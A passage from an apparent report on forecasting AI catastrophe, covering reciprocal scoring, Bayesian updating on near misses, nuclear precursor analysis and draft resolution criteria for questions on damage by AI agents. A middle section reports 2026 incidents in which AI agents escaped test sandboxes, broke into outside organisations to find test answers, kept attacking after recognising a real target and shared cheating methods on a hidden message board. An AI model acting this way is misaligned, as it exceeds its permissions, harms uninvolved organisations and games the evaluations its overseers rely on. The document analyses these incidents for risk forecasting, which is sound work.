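The models were worse at judging how much a piece of news should change a forecast. In Freeciv, a game similar to Civilization, the researchers revealed one fact about the future and asked the same question again. When the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, ignoring the fact would have worked just as well. Models may likewise be more reliable when they claim that a patch made a large AI-related loss less likely than when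 they claim that losses would have passed $1 billion without it, because the second claim requires judging the size of the effect as well as its direction.

Every model also overestimated the chance of rare events in a city-building game. Average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events with an average chance of 1.5%. This is a reason to be wary of an AI model's unaided opinion on how close a disaster came to happening.

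Engineers can copy real AI systems, which they can't do with the Soviet Union. Investigators could rebuild the payment system on a closed network, like the one the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking, leave the vulnerability unpatched, and run the same agents against it 100 times. If the agents get in on 60 runs, the chance that the attack would have worked in the replica is about 60%, with a standard error of 5 points. These runs would provide little evidence about how quickly the bank's staff would have noticed the attack, or how much money would have been lost before they shut the system down. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators are also simpler than the real world, and that nobody has yet tested whether models that improve in simulation forecast reality any better.

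### Predicting another group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams and grades each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. This doesn't require a rerun of events, or any outcome at all, so it works equally well for the chance of extinction by 2100 and the chance that losses would have passed $1 billion without the patch.

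If forecasters expect the other team to look for the right answer, their best way to predict that team's median is to look for it too. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing strategy alone. Another equilibrium is for everyone to write 1% without thinking, because 1% is the best reply for anyone who expects the others to write it. The teams could also agree on a number in advance. Karger and colleagues say organisers need ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

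They also propose "shadowing", pairing every question that will take years to resolve with a reciprocal question that organisers can score immediately. Earlier research by Karger and others found a strong correlation between the two kinds of score, at least over short periods. This is the main evidence that reciprocal scoring tracks accuracy.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method for questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. This let people with unusual views state them without losing points, but it also meant that the reciprocal score rewarded the prediction about other people and not the forecast that readers would quote. Hadshar compares the medians of all participants with those of the fifth who scored best:

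| Group | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29 or 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

Here a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in the population to below 5,000. The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the experts, the difference for extinction was more than tenfold, but it is based on only five people.

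If reciprocal scores track long-range accuracy, this is evidence that the danger is smaller than most AI experts think. A simpler explanation is that superforecasters may just know what their friends think, since they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. They beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions also did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, whereas reciprocal scores did, so reciprocal scores were probably measuring something other than accuracy.

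The deeper objection is that two groups can share an error. Write the logarithm of each group's estimate as the logarithm of the truth, plus an error s that both groups make, plus a separate error of its own, e₁ or e₂. The gap between the groups is

(truth + s + e₁) − (truth + s + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

An error that both groups share cancels out when their estimates are compared. If both groups are too low by a factor of ten, and their separate errors are typically a factor of 1.5, their estimates will usually be within about a factor of two of each other, so both will score well despite being badly wrong. Shared errors may be small on short-term questions about elections or prices, which would explain the correlation with accuracy. They may be large on AI, since leading forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year.

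Estimates of what Anthropic's policies achieve show how easily forecasts can agree because they share a model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to try 14 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. For the longer wait, he estimates delays of about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. The milestones differ, but the figures fit together well, as expected given that both sets came from the AI Futures Project's model. Reciprocal scoring would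 give both parties good scores without testing whether that model is right.

Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing groups that disagree about the underlying theory and by mixing in questions that will resolve soon, without telling forecasters which answers they will check. They should also be careful how they describe the alternative history. In 2001, Tetlock and Lebow asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis, and had some of them first break down its possible violent endings into more and more specific types. Those experts thought that war had remained possible for longer. Imagining the details can correct for hindsight, but it can also inflate the total probability, because each vivid scenario seems likelier than it should. Organisers would catch some of this inflation by asking panellists for the chance of every outcome, including no damage, and checking that the answers add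 up to 100%.

### Which claims can earn a score

A claim such as "the patch halves break-ins" can be scored in the ordinary way if it covers many similar cases and the treatment is randomly assigned. That doesn't mean the same claim can be scored for a single customer. Suppose 2% of unpatched customers and 1% of patched customers have a break-in, and a patched customer who had none says the patch prevented one. If the patch never makes a system more vulnerable, this is true of about 1% of such customers. If it protects some and exposes others, it could be true of up to 2%. The experiment cannot show which customers the patch protected, however many take part.

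Organisers can score a claim about how a system would have behaved if engineers can rebuild the system and run it again. Investigators should publish the test conditions and collect forecasts before the first rerun, just as organisers should fix thresholds before they see the damage.

Claims about a single course of history can only be argued. Examples are the claims about the 1991 coup and about the 2 to 3 days from Anthropic's delay. Conditional forecasts made in advance are better evidence than explanations made afterwards, because the forecaster at least did not invent the condition to explain a failure. A reciprocal score can show whether other skilled people find a claim plausible, but organisers should report it separately from accuracy scores and never average the two.

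For the payment system, the judge should leave the answer as No and publish the experts' claim beside it, with their evidence and the date they first made it. The experts could earn a score by predicting how often the agents get into an unpatched replica. No test can score their $1 billion figure, because it depends on how a bank, its customers and its regulators would have responded to events that didn't happen.

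## What a near miss says about a larger catastrophe

The attack on the payment system caused no losses, but it is still evidence about how likely a worse attack is. It shows that agents can come close to crippling a payment system, which is a reason to worry more, but something stopped them, which is a reason to worry less. Which reason is stronger depends on what people disagreed about beforehand.

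### When a near miss favours the pessimist

A precursor is a lesser event that would be one step on the way to a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, shows how much a precursor should change someone's mind. It is simplest in odds form. For two rival views, A and B,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if A is right) / (chance of the evidence if B is right)

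The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose Eva puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% a year and Finn puts it at 0.2%. They agree that every catastrophe begins as a precursor, that there is at most one precursor a year, and that one precursor in twenty becomes a catastrophe. Eva's forecast then implies a 40% chance of a precursor each year, since a twentieth of 40% is 2%, and Finn's implies a 4% chance.

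| What happens in a year | Eva's probability | Finn's probability | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precursor | 60% | 96% | Finn, 1.6 to 1 |
| Precursor but no catastrophe | 38% | 3.8% | Eva, 10 to 1 |
| Catastrophe | 2% | 0.2% | Eva, 10 to 1 |

Eva and Finn agree about what happens after a precursor, so a near miss supports Eva's view over Finn's as strongly as a catastrophe would. If a judge recorded only whether there was a catastrophe, the near-miss year would be a No, which favours Finn slightly, by a factor of 1.02.

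Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Eva is right and an 80% chance that Finn is right starts with odds of 1 to 4 on Eva. A near miss changes those odds to 10 to 4, or a 71% chance that Eva is right, and raises this person's estimate of the yearly risk from 0.56% to 1.5%. A quiet year instead lowers the estimate from 0.56% to 0.44%. It takes about five quiet years to cancel out one near miss.

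Questions about precursors also show sooner which forecaster is better. With the log score, it took about 530 independent questions to tell a forecaster who says 2% from one who says 0.2%, but it takes only about 18 questions about precursors to tell Eva from Finn.

### When the same near miss settles nothing

Now suppose Eva and Finn both expect a precursor in 40% of years, but Eva thinks 5% of precursors become catastrophes and Finn thinks 0.5% do. Their yearly risks are still 2% and 0.2%.

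| What happens in a year | Eva's probability | Finn's probability | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precursor | 60% | 60% | neither |
| Precursor but no catastrophe | 38% | 39.8% | Finn, 1.05 to 1 |
| Catastrophe | 2% | 0.2% | Eva, 10 to 1 |

The near miss is now very weak evidence in Finn's favour. It would take about 50 near misses without a catastrophe to favour Finn by 10 to 1.

Both cases follow from one formula. If r is the yearly chance of a precursor and e is the chance that it escalates, the likelihood ratio of a near miss is

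(r₁ / r₂) × (1 − e₁) / (1 − e₂)

The first fraction is the evidence about how common the hazard is, and the second is the evidence about how well people contain it. When both forecasters think escalation is unlikely, the second fraction is close to 1, so a single near miss gives little reassurance. It gives more when one forecaster expected half of all precursors to escalate, because that forecaster's odds fall by about half relative to a rival who expected 1% to escalate.

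A forecaster who publishes only "2% a year" hasn't said which of these cases applies. Before a near miss happens, readers need both the chance of a precursor and the chance that it escalates, because afterwards each side can choose the pair of numbers that supports its view.

### Near misses that look like successes

People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same management decisions, but in one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck saved it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another exercise, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and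 wait, and those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to drive.

The manager's case is plainly an error, since the quality of the decisions didn't depend on the luck. The rover's case is less clear. Suppose its controllers think the rover is equally likely to be sturdy, failing in 5% of storms, or fragile, failing in 40%. Its chance of failing in the first storm is then 22.5%. That chance falls to 18.5% after one safe crossing and 12% after three, so some extra confidence is justified. But if engineers already know from tests that the rover fails in 20% of storms, three safe crossings shouldn't change that estimate.

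The details of a crossing can also change which hypothesis it supports. Suppose the rover gets through with one wheel nearly torn off, which happens to 30% of fragile rovers and 2% of sturdy ones. That favours "fragile" by 15 to 1. Someone who records it as just another safe crossing will misjudge both which hypothesis it favours and how strongly.

Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin suggest that people's reactions to a near miss depend on how it is described. People who read about hurricanes that had spared a house tended to become complacent, but they were more inclined to buy insurance if the description made clear how easily the storm could have done damage. A judge who records a near miss should therefore write down what prevented the harm, for example "the attack failed because of a patch issued the day before" rather than just "the attack failed."

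### How American regulators put a number on a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed near misses at reactors, which it calls precursors, for more than four decades. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors with the methods it already used to predict accidents (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the next year, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

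The catastrophe here is damage to a reactor's core. By law, plants must report safety failures and departures from their licence conditions to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor screens these reports against fixed criteria and discards about 85% of them. An analyst assesses the rest using another NRC risk assessment, a simple calculation, or a computer model of the plant adjusted to match what happened. A second analyst checks the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event above the threshold.

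The models consist largely of event trees, in which each branch is a safeguard that works or fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The second generator works, so nothing worse happens. The analyst treats the first generator as broken but gives the second its usual chance of failing. If that chance is 3%, and operators would then fail to restore power in time in 10% of cases, the chance of core damage was 0.03 × 0.10, or 3 in 1,000. The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability.

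When a safeguard is broken but no accident begins, the analyst calculates how much the fault increased the risk while it lasted. If a faulty pump raises the chance of core damage from 20 to 50 in a million per year, and the fault lasts three months, the increase is 30 × ¼, or 7.5 in a million.

The NRC sorts the results by size:

| Class | Chance of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|
| Precursor | at least 1 in 1,000,000 |
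| Important precursor | at least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | at least 1 in 1,000 |

For some plants, the lowest threshold is higher when an accident sequence has begun, so that routine shutdowns do not fill the list. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. NRC (1999) gives a safety goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, which gives officials far more to check than a goal of "no meltdowns" would.

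The worst precursor on the NRC's list happened at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled safety systems. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%. It gives a 30% chance for a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where a failed power supply misled the operators about the water level in the steam generators. If both figures are right, the expected number of core-damage accidents from the two events is 0.7, but a yes-or-no record of core damage would include neither event.

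The list leaves out the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 because it damaged the core. It includes an event at the same reactor in April 1978, when relief valves failed to close properly (6 in 1,000), and one at Davis-Besse in Ohio in September 1977, when a valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open (1 in 1,000). The same kind of valve stuck open in the 1979 accident and played a central part in it. Analysts calculated these probabilities only after the programme began, so nobody had them before the accident, when they would have been most useful.

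Such figures also show why a count of near misses is a poor measure of danger. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times that of the other 72. A forecaster who predicted the number of precursors exactly could still have badly misjudged the total risk.

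### What the nuclear figures leave out

A conditional probability is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the nuclear industry's risk calculations overly optimistic. It objected that they covered damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel stored in pools, and that the NRC made plant owners do the calculations without setting minimum standards. The NRC's advisory committee defended the method in a 2000 reply, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, but accepted that "completeness remains an issue", since analysts may have missed some ways for an accident to unfold. It thought they were unlikely to have missed any major ones, because so many different people had looked for them.

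In *Accident Sequence Frequency Analysis*, a 1990 conference paper, Camp cautions that accidents left out of risk models as unimportant might now be the main danger, because the models had helped engineers make the accidents they did include extremely rare. For example, the NRC acknowledges that most of its plant models still do not include fires and floods inside the plant, although the worst precursor on its list was a fire. Analysts have to estimate those risks separately, and more roughly.

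Comparisons over time are also unreliable. The programme's first report estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–1979, and the next estimated 0.16 for 1980–1981, a fourteenfold fall. Plants had become safer after Three Mile Island, but Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the reports, because the NRC kept changing its screening criteria and models. Comparisons of AI incident counts would be unreliable for the same reason if companies changed what they searched for.

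The figures can still be used to compare events. An error that affects every event equally, such as ignoring the fuel pools, doesn't necessarily change which near miss was worst. It matters more when estimating the actual chance of a meltdown, which is the kind of number that forecasters of AI catastrophe try to give.

### What AI would need

Sattison lists four requirements for a precursor programme: a recognised authority to run it, reliable reporting, consistent criteria, and risk models mature enough that people trust them to include the main accident sequences. The nuclear industry had a head start on reporting, since the law already required it and the NRC had inspectors at every plant.

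Researchers could build a reporting system for AI incidents fairly quickly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a monitor that labels AI events as incidents or hazards, as in its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). The harder problem is that no one has an agreed model of how an AI accident would unfold. Suppose two analysts assess an agent that has broken into an outside system without permission. The figures are invented:

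| Next step | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices for a week | 50% | 10% |
| The agent then gains control of something critical | 20% | 5% |
| Defenders fail to stop it before losses reach $1 billion | 10% | 2% |
| All three | 1% | 0.01% |

The two analysts' estimates differ by a factor of four or five at each step and by a factor of 100 overall. Under the NRC's standard, the event would be a significant precursor by one analyst's estimate and would barely qualify as an important one by the other's. The analysts may also disagree about which steps to include, since someone who fears that an agent will copy itself and wait would draw a different tree.

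Nuclear analysts can base many of their branches on how often pumps and generators have failed. Rerunning agents in sealed networks could supply similar figures for some steps of an AI accident. But a generator that failed 3% of the time last year will probably fail about as often this year, while an AI company may replace its agent with a more capable one within months, which could make the old figures out of date. For now, analysts should publish the whole tree instead of only the final probability, so that readers can see which step they disagree about.

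### A disagreement that near misses barely touch

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for events by 2030 that would change people's minds about AI catastrophe. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents try to work out together why they disagree. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. They read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

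| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said the project's arguments were not what changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between them.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would move their forecasts most. One of the strongest was whether METR, which measures AI capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute says that sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of danger. The worried experts would be reassured if years of progress passed without such a finding. Even so, the institute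 expects the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

Bayes' rule helps to explain why. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% multiplies the odds by 208, so the evidence would have to be 208 times as likely in worlds where AI later causes a catastrophe as in worlds where it does not. It could therefore occur in at most one in 208 of the safe worlds. If a sceptic expects an alarming incident in half of the safe worlds, that incident can at most double the odds, raising the probability to about 0.24%.

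The two groups also resemble Eva and Finn in the second case, because much of their disagreement is about escalation. Both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, but they disagreed about whether AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. A near miss early in the chain provides little evidence about the last two. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes and the worried experts 40%, so they also disagreed about speed.

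The institute points out that there is unlikely to be a single question that would settle a large disagreement, since people who knew of one would already disagree less. That is a fair defence of the method, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few years of incidents will produce a consensus.

### Which questions would change minds

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees* (2024), also for the institute. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

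The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which combines the size of each possible change in belief with its probability. A simple version uses squared changes, as the Brier score does:

value = P(Yes) × (belief if Yes − belief now)² + P(No) × (belief if No − belief now)²

Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, and a warning sign with a 10% chance of appearing would raise the forecast to 5%. If the sign does not appear, the forecast must fall to 0.56%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 1%. The sign's value is the expected squared change in the forecast, which is 0.10 × 0.04² + 0.90 × 0.0044², or 0.00018. An oracle who revealed whether extinction would happen would provide a value of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, so the warning sign is worth 1.8% as much as the oracle. An event that would raise the forecast to 50%, but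 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, is worth 0.24% as much.

McCaslin and colleagues also report each question's value as a percentage of the maximum. These were the highest averages among the superforecasters:

| Question | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or other basic access | 3.55% |
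| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind modern AI | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% |
| Technology makes extinction-level pathogens feasible | 1.37% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

Three of the top four are precursors in which AI does some harm or tries to gain power. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is good evidence that platforms could choose better questions, though it rests on the quick judgments of eight people, most of them sceptical about AI risk. The worried experts cared more about questions on whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI.

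The values also depend on forecasters' predictions of their own future beliefs. In Tetlock's 1998 study, experts whose predictions had failed stayed almost as confident as those who had been right, so forecasters may not update as much as they say they will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### The agents that left their tests

The disclosures of 2026 let us apply these ideas to real near misses. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

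This led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it found six in which its models, wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, had broken into three outside organisations. On 5 August, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both disclosed that more agents had escaped their tests, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

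The incidents can be read as alarming because agents from two leading companies attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. One of Anthropic's older models kept going after it recognised that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models was using a hidden message board to share ways of cheating on tests.

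The reassuring reading is that the harm was limited and the conditions were unusual. The companies had deliberately weakened or removed safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its newest model stopped by itself once it identified the target as real.

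That last point is weaker evidence than it sounds, as Anthropic acknowledges. The model stopped in one of the six runs. Even if all the models were equally likely to stop, there would be a one in six chance that this run was the newest model's.

Readers can multiply the likelihood ratios from several incidents only if the incidents are independent. Independent incidents at four organisations, each favouring Eva over Finn by 10 to 1, would together favour her by 10,000 to 1. Anthropic's three incidents, however, all came from tests with the same outside partner and the same misunderstanding about internet access, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

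The missed intrusions matter more for how people should interpret earlier years. A quiet year favoured Finn by 1.6 to 1 only if someone would have noticed a precursor. If people notice just one precursor in ten, Eva expects a reported precursor in 4% of years and Finn in 0.4%, so a year without reports favours Finn by only 1.04 to 1. A reported precursor still favours Eva by 10 to 1. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but April and the months after it would have looked quiet until Anthropic searched its records in July. The lack of reports before that summer and the rise during it are therefore poor evidence that agents were safe and then suddenly became more dangerous.

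The disclosures should have shifted the views of people who doubted that agents would break into outside systems without being told to. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a break-in could grow into a billion-dollar loss, because every case stopped well short of that and the usual safeguards were not in place. Someone who already expected break-ins and doubted only that they would escalate therefore has little reason to change their forecast.

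The incidents may have met the conditions of one of the superforecasters' top questions. In McCaslin and colleagues' summary, the question about power-seeking resolves Yes if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million after it does something such as hacking. OpenAI says it deactivated an internal prototype after the Hugging Face incident. A judge would need to know what the prototype cost, and whether the question covers shutting down a model that was trying to cheat on a test. The forecasters who rated the question probably imagined something worse, in which case a Yes should change their minds less than they predicted.

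METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, are assessing the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic has been discussing a similar review with METR. Reviewers could contribute most by testing the step that forecasters disagree about. Reruns with the usual safeguards on and off would show how often the agents stop, how often defenders notice, and how far the agents get when neither happens.

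## A worked set of questions on damage by AI agents

The question about $1 billion of damage by AI agents is so far one sentence long, but a judge would need a page of rules to answer it. An organiser can work out most of those rules from how such questions usually go wrong.

### Dafoe's test

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a test for forecasting questions about AI. Let E be the important event and Y a Yes on the question. The question is an accurate indicator if

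P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

A question should resolve Yes if E happens and No if it doesn't. Dafoe counts the near occurrence of the event as part of E, so the $1 billion question fails the first half of the test. If agents cause $0.9 billion of damage, the event has nearly occurred, but the question resolves No.

A question fails the second half if an unimportant event can produce a Yes. Forecasters once estimated the chance of a deadly incident in the South China Sea by 2018. The concern was a clash between rival states, but a fatal accident between a warship and a fishing boat would also have counted. Similarly, "Will a government nationalise an AI laboratory?" could resolve Yes if the United States took over General Motors to rescue its car factories, because the company also did research on self-driving cars.

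Another fault is harder to spot because a question can be worded clearly while its answer depends on something irrelevant. The answer to "When will an AI play the video game Angry Birds better than any human?" depended mostly on whether anyone with money and skill would try, since the game's yearly AI contest attracted little interest and its results were getting worse. That made the answer a poor measure of how well machines understand physical objects, which is what the question seems to be about. "How many incidents will AI developers report to California in 2027?" has the same fault, since the number depends heavily on what the law requires them to report.

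Organisers can also set a threshold so extreme that the answer is hardly in doubt. Asking whether yearly investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion, for example, teaches nobody anything. Other questions give forecasters no reason to be honest. If the world ends, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so forecasters lose nothing by giving that outcome the lowest probability allowed. The series on AI damage therefore stops at $10 billion, a level of damage that forecasters and judges would survive.

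### The criteria in full

An organiser could publish these rules before forecasting opens:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Damage questions | From 1 January to 31 December 2027, will AI agents acting without authorisation cause total damage worldwide of at least $0.1 billion? At least $1 billion? At least $10 billion? |
| Precursor question | In the same period, will such an agent gain the power to shut down or alter a system that a million people rely on? The answer is also Yes if an agent picked out such a system as a target without anyone telling it to, and had a method of gaining this power that works in at least half of 100 trials on a copy of the system. It is also Yes if damage reaches $0.1 billion. |
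| AI agent | Software in which a machine-learning model chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer or network without a person approving each one. The model's size and maker do not matter. |
| Without authorisation | The owner of the affected system or property did not consent to the action, and no person told the agent to take it or deliberately set it up to do so. Instructions from outsiders, such as text hidden in a web page, count as telling. Carelessness does not. |
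| Caused by | Logs or other direct evidence show that the agent took the action that destroyed, altered, stole or shut down something. An action that the agent tricked a person into taking counts as its own. |
| Damage | Repairs, stolen money, ransoms, and income that the affected organisations and their direct customers lose within 90 days, plus $10 million for each death. Falls in share prices, fines and legal costs do not count, nor do incidents below $1 million. All losses count on the date of the agent's action. |
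| Sources | The judges make a best estimate from published accounts by the affected organisations and the agent's developer. If these are missing or conflict, the judges turn to insurers and government agencies, and then to their own calculations. |
| Judges | The organiser names three people and a reserve in advance: for example, an investigator of computer intrusions, an insurance loss adjuster and an AI security researcher. None may work for an AI developer, own shares in one, forecast on these questions or see the forecasts. |
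| Verdict | Each judge privately gives a probability of Yes for each question. The organiser records the median, but records 1 if all three are above 95% and 0 if all three are below 5%. The judges also publish their damage estimate, the largest single incident and their reasons. |
| Dates | The judges consider evidence that becomes public by 30 June 2028 and report by 30 September 2028. |

Requiring a machine-learning model excludes MCAS, the Boeing software that a reader of an earlier draft question wanted to count. A minimum model size would exclude too much. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Researchers at the University of Toronto powered it with publicly available AI models that run on local machines. A question limited to the largest models would miss damage from a worm like that.

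Under the authorisation rule, the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 count as unauthorised, because nobody had told the models to attack real organisations and those organisations had not consented. Damage does not count if a criminal gang steers the agent, because the question is about agents that do harm without anyone telling them to.

The question has to count damage caused by carelessness, or it would exclude much of what people worry about. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, claiming that a lack of safeguards led to it. If the question excluded negligence, a court ruling in California's favour could change such an incident from a Yes to a No. The courts may take years to decide, so the question's judges should not have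 to wait for them.

Under the rule on causes, judges decide what the agent did, which logs can show. They don't decide whether the damage would have happened without the agent, because no judge can settle that kind of counterfactual claim. Tracing damage to an agent may take time. Stimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* that the company took a week to connect the attack with its own agent. If the logs are incomplete, the judges can give a probability between 0 and 1.

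The damage rule covers ransoms and deaths because earlier questions left them unclear or treated them differently. At $10 million per death, an agent that killed 60 people but broke little would add $0.6 billion to the total, enough to resolve the lowest threshold Yes, whereas without the clause on deaths it would add almost nothing. The $10 million figure comes from one of the Manifold questions described earlier, and other values are defensible. California's law on advanced AI treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to more than $1 billion of damage, which implies up to $20 million per death or injury.

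The rules ask for the judges' best estimate because a single official figure may never appear. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, words many of its questions this way and has a "resolution council" supply the estimate. The fallback sources guard against missing data, a common reason that questions fail. An expert checked a sample of 100 automatically written questions for Bosse and colleagues, and all three that needed annulling lacked data from their sources. A US government shutdown had stopped one set of data, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures for the other two.

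If the judges disagree, the median prevents one of them from deciding the result. Suppose two judges give the $1 billion question 60% and 70%. The median is 60% whether the third says 35% or 0%, while the average would drop from 55% to 43%. The 5% rule deals with judges who are too cautious. Without it, if judges gave 3% to every question in a year when nothing happened, a forecaster who believed the chance of $10 billion in damage was 0.5% would do best by reporting about 3.5%.

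The six months for new evidence allow for slow discovery. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Judges who closed the record after a month would have missed it.

### Defining a precursor

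The precursor question is the hardest to word, because almost any odd behaviour by an agent could be a first step towards disaster. Hoefer reports that three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 covering "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but "created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

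That definition suits engineers, who want to hear about every warning sign, but it is too broad for this question. In another episode Anthropic disclosed, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which officials processed. This looks like a control incident, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a billion-dollar loss. Under the criteria above, the model acted without authorisation but did no countable damage and gained no power over an important system, so all four questions would resolve No.

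The trials on a copy are meant to cover the payment-system attack, which a patch happened to prevent. Engineers can test the agents' method on an unpatched copy, and the logs may show that the agents had chosen the target. Requiring success in half of the trials is arbitrary, but some minimum is needed to exclude methods that would rarely have worked.

The precursor question also resolves Yes whenever damage reaches $0.1 billion, so its probability can't be lower than that of the first damage threshold. Dividing a forecaster's probability for a damage threshold by their probability for a precursor gives the chance they assign to escalation. Suppose Ana gives the precursor question 80% and $1 billion in damage 20%, while Ben gives them 30% and 2%. In a year with a precursor, Ana thinks the chance of $1 billion in damage is 25%, and Ben thinks it is about 7%. They disagree about both how likely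 a precursor is and how likely it is to escalate, so neither can later claim that they disagreed about only one.

### Which records a judge could use

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

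- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
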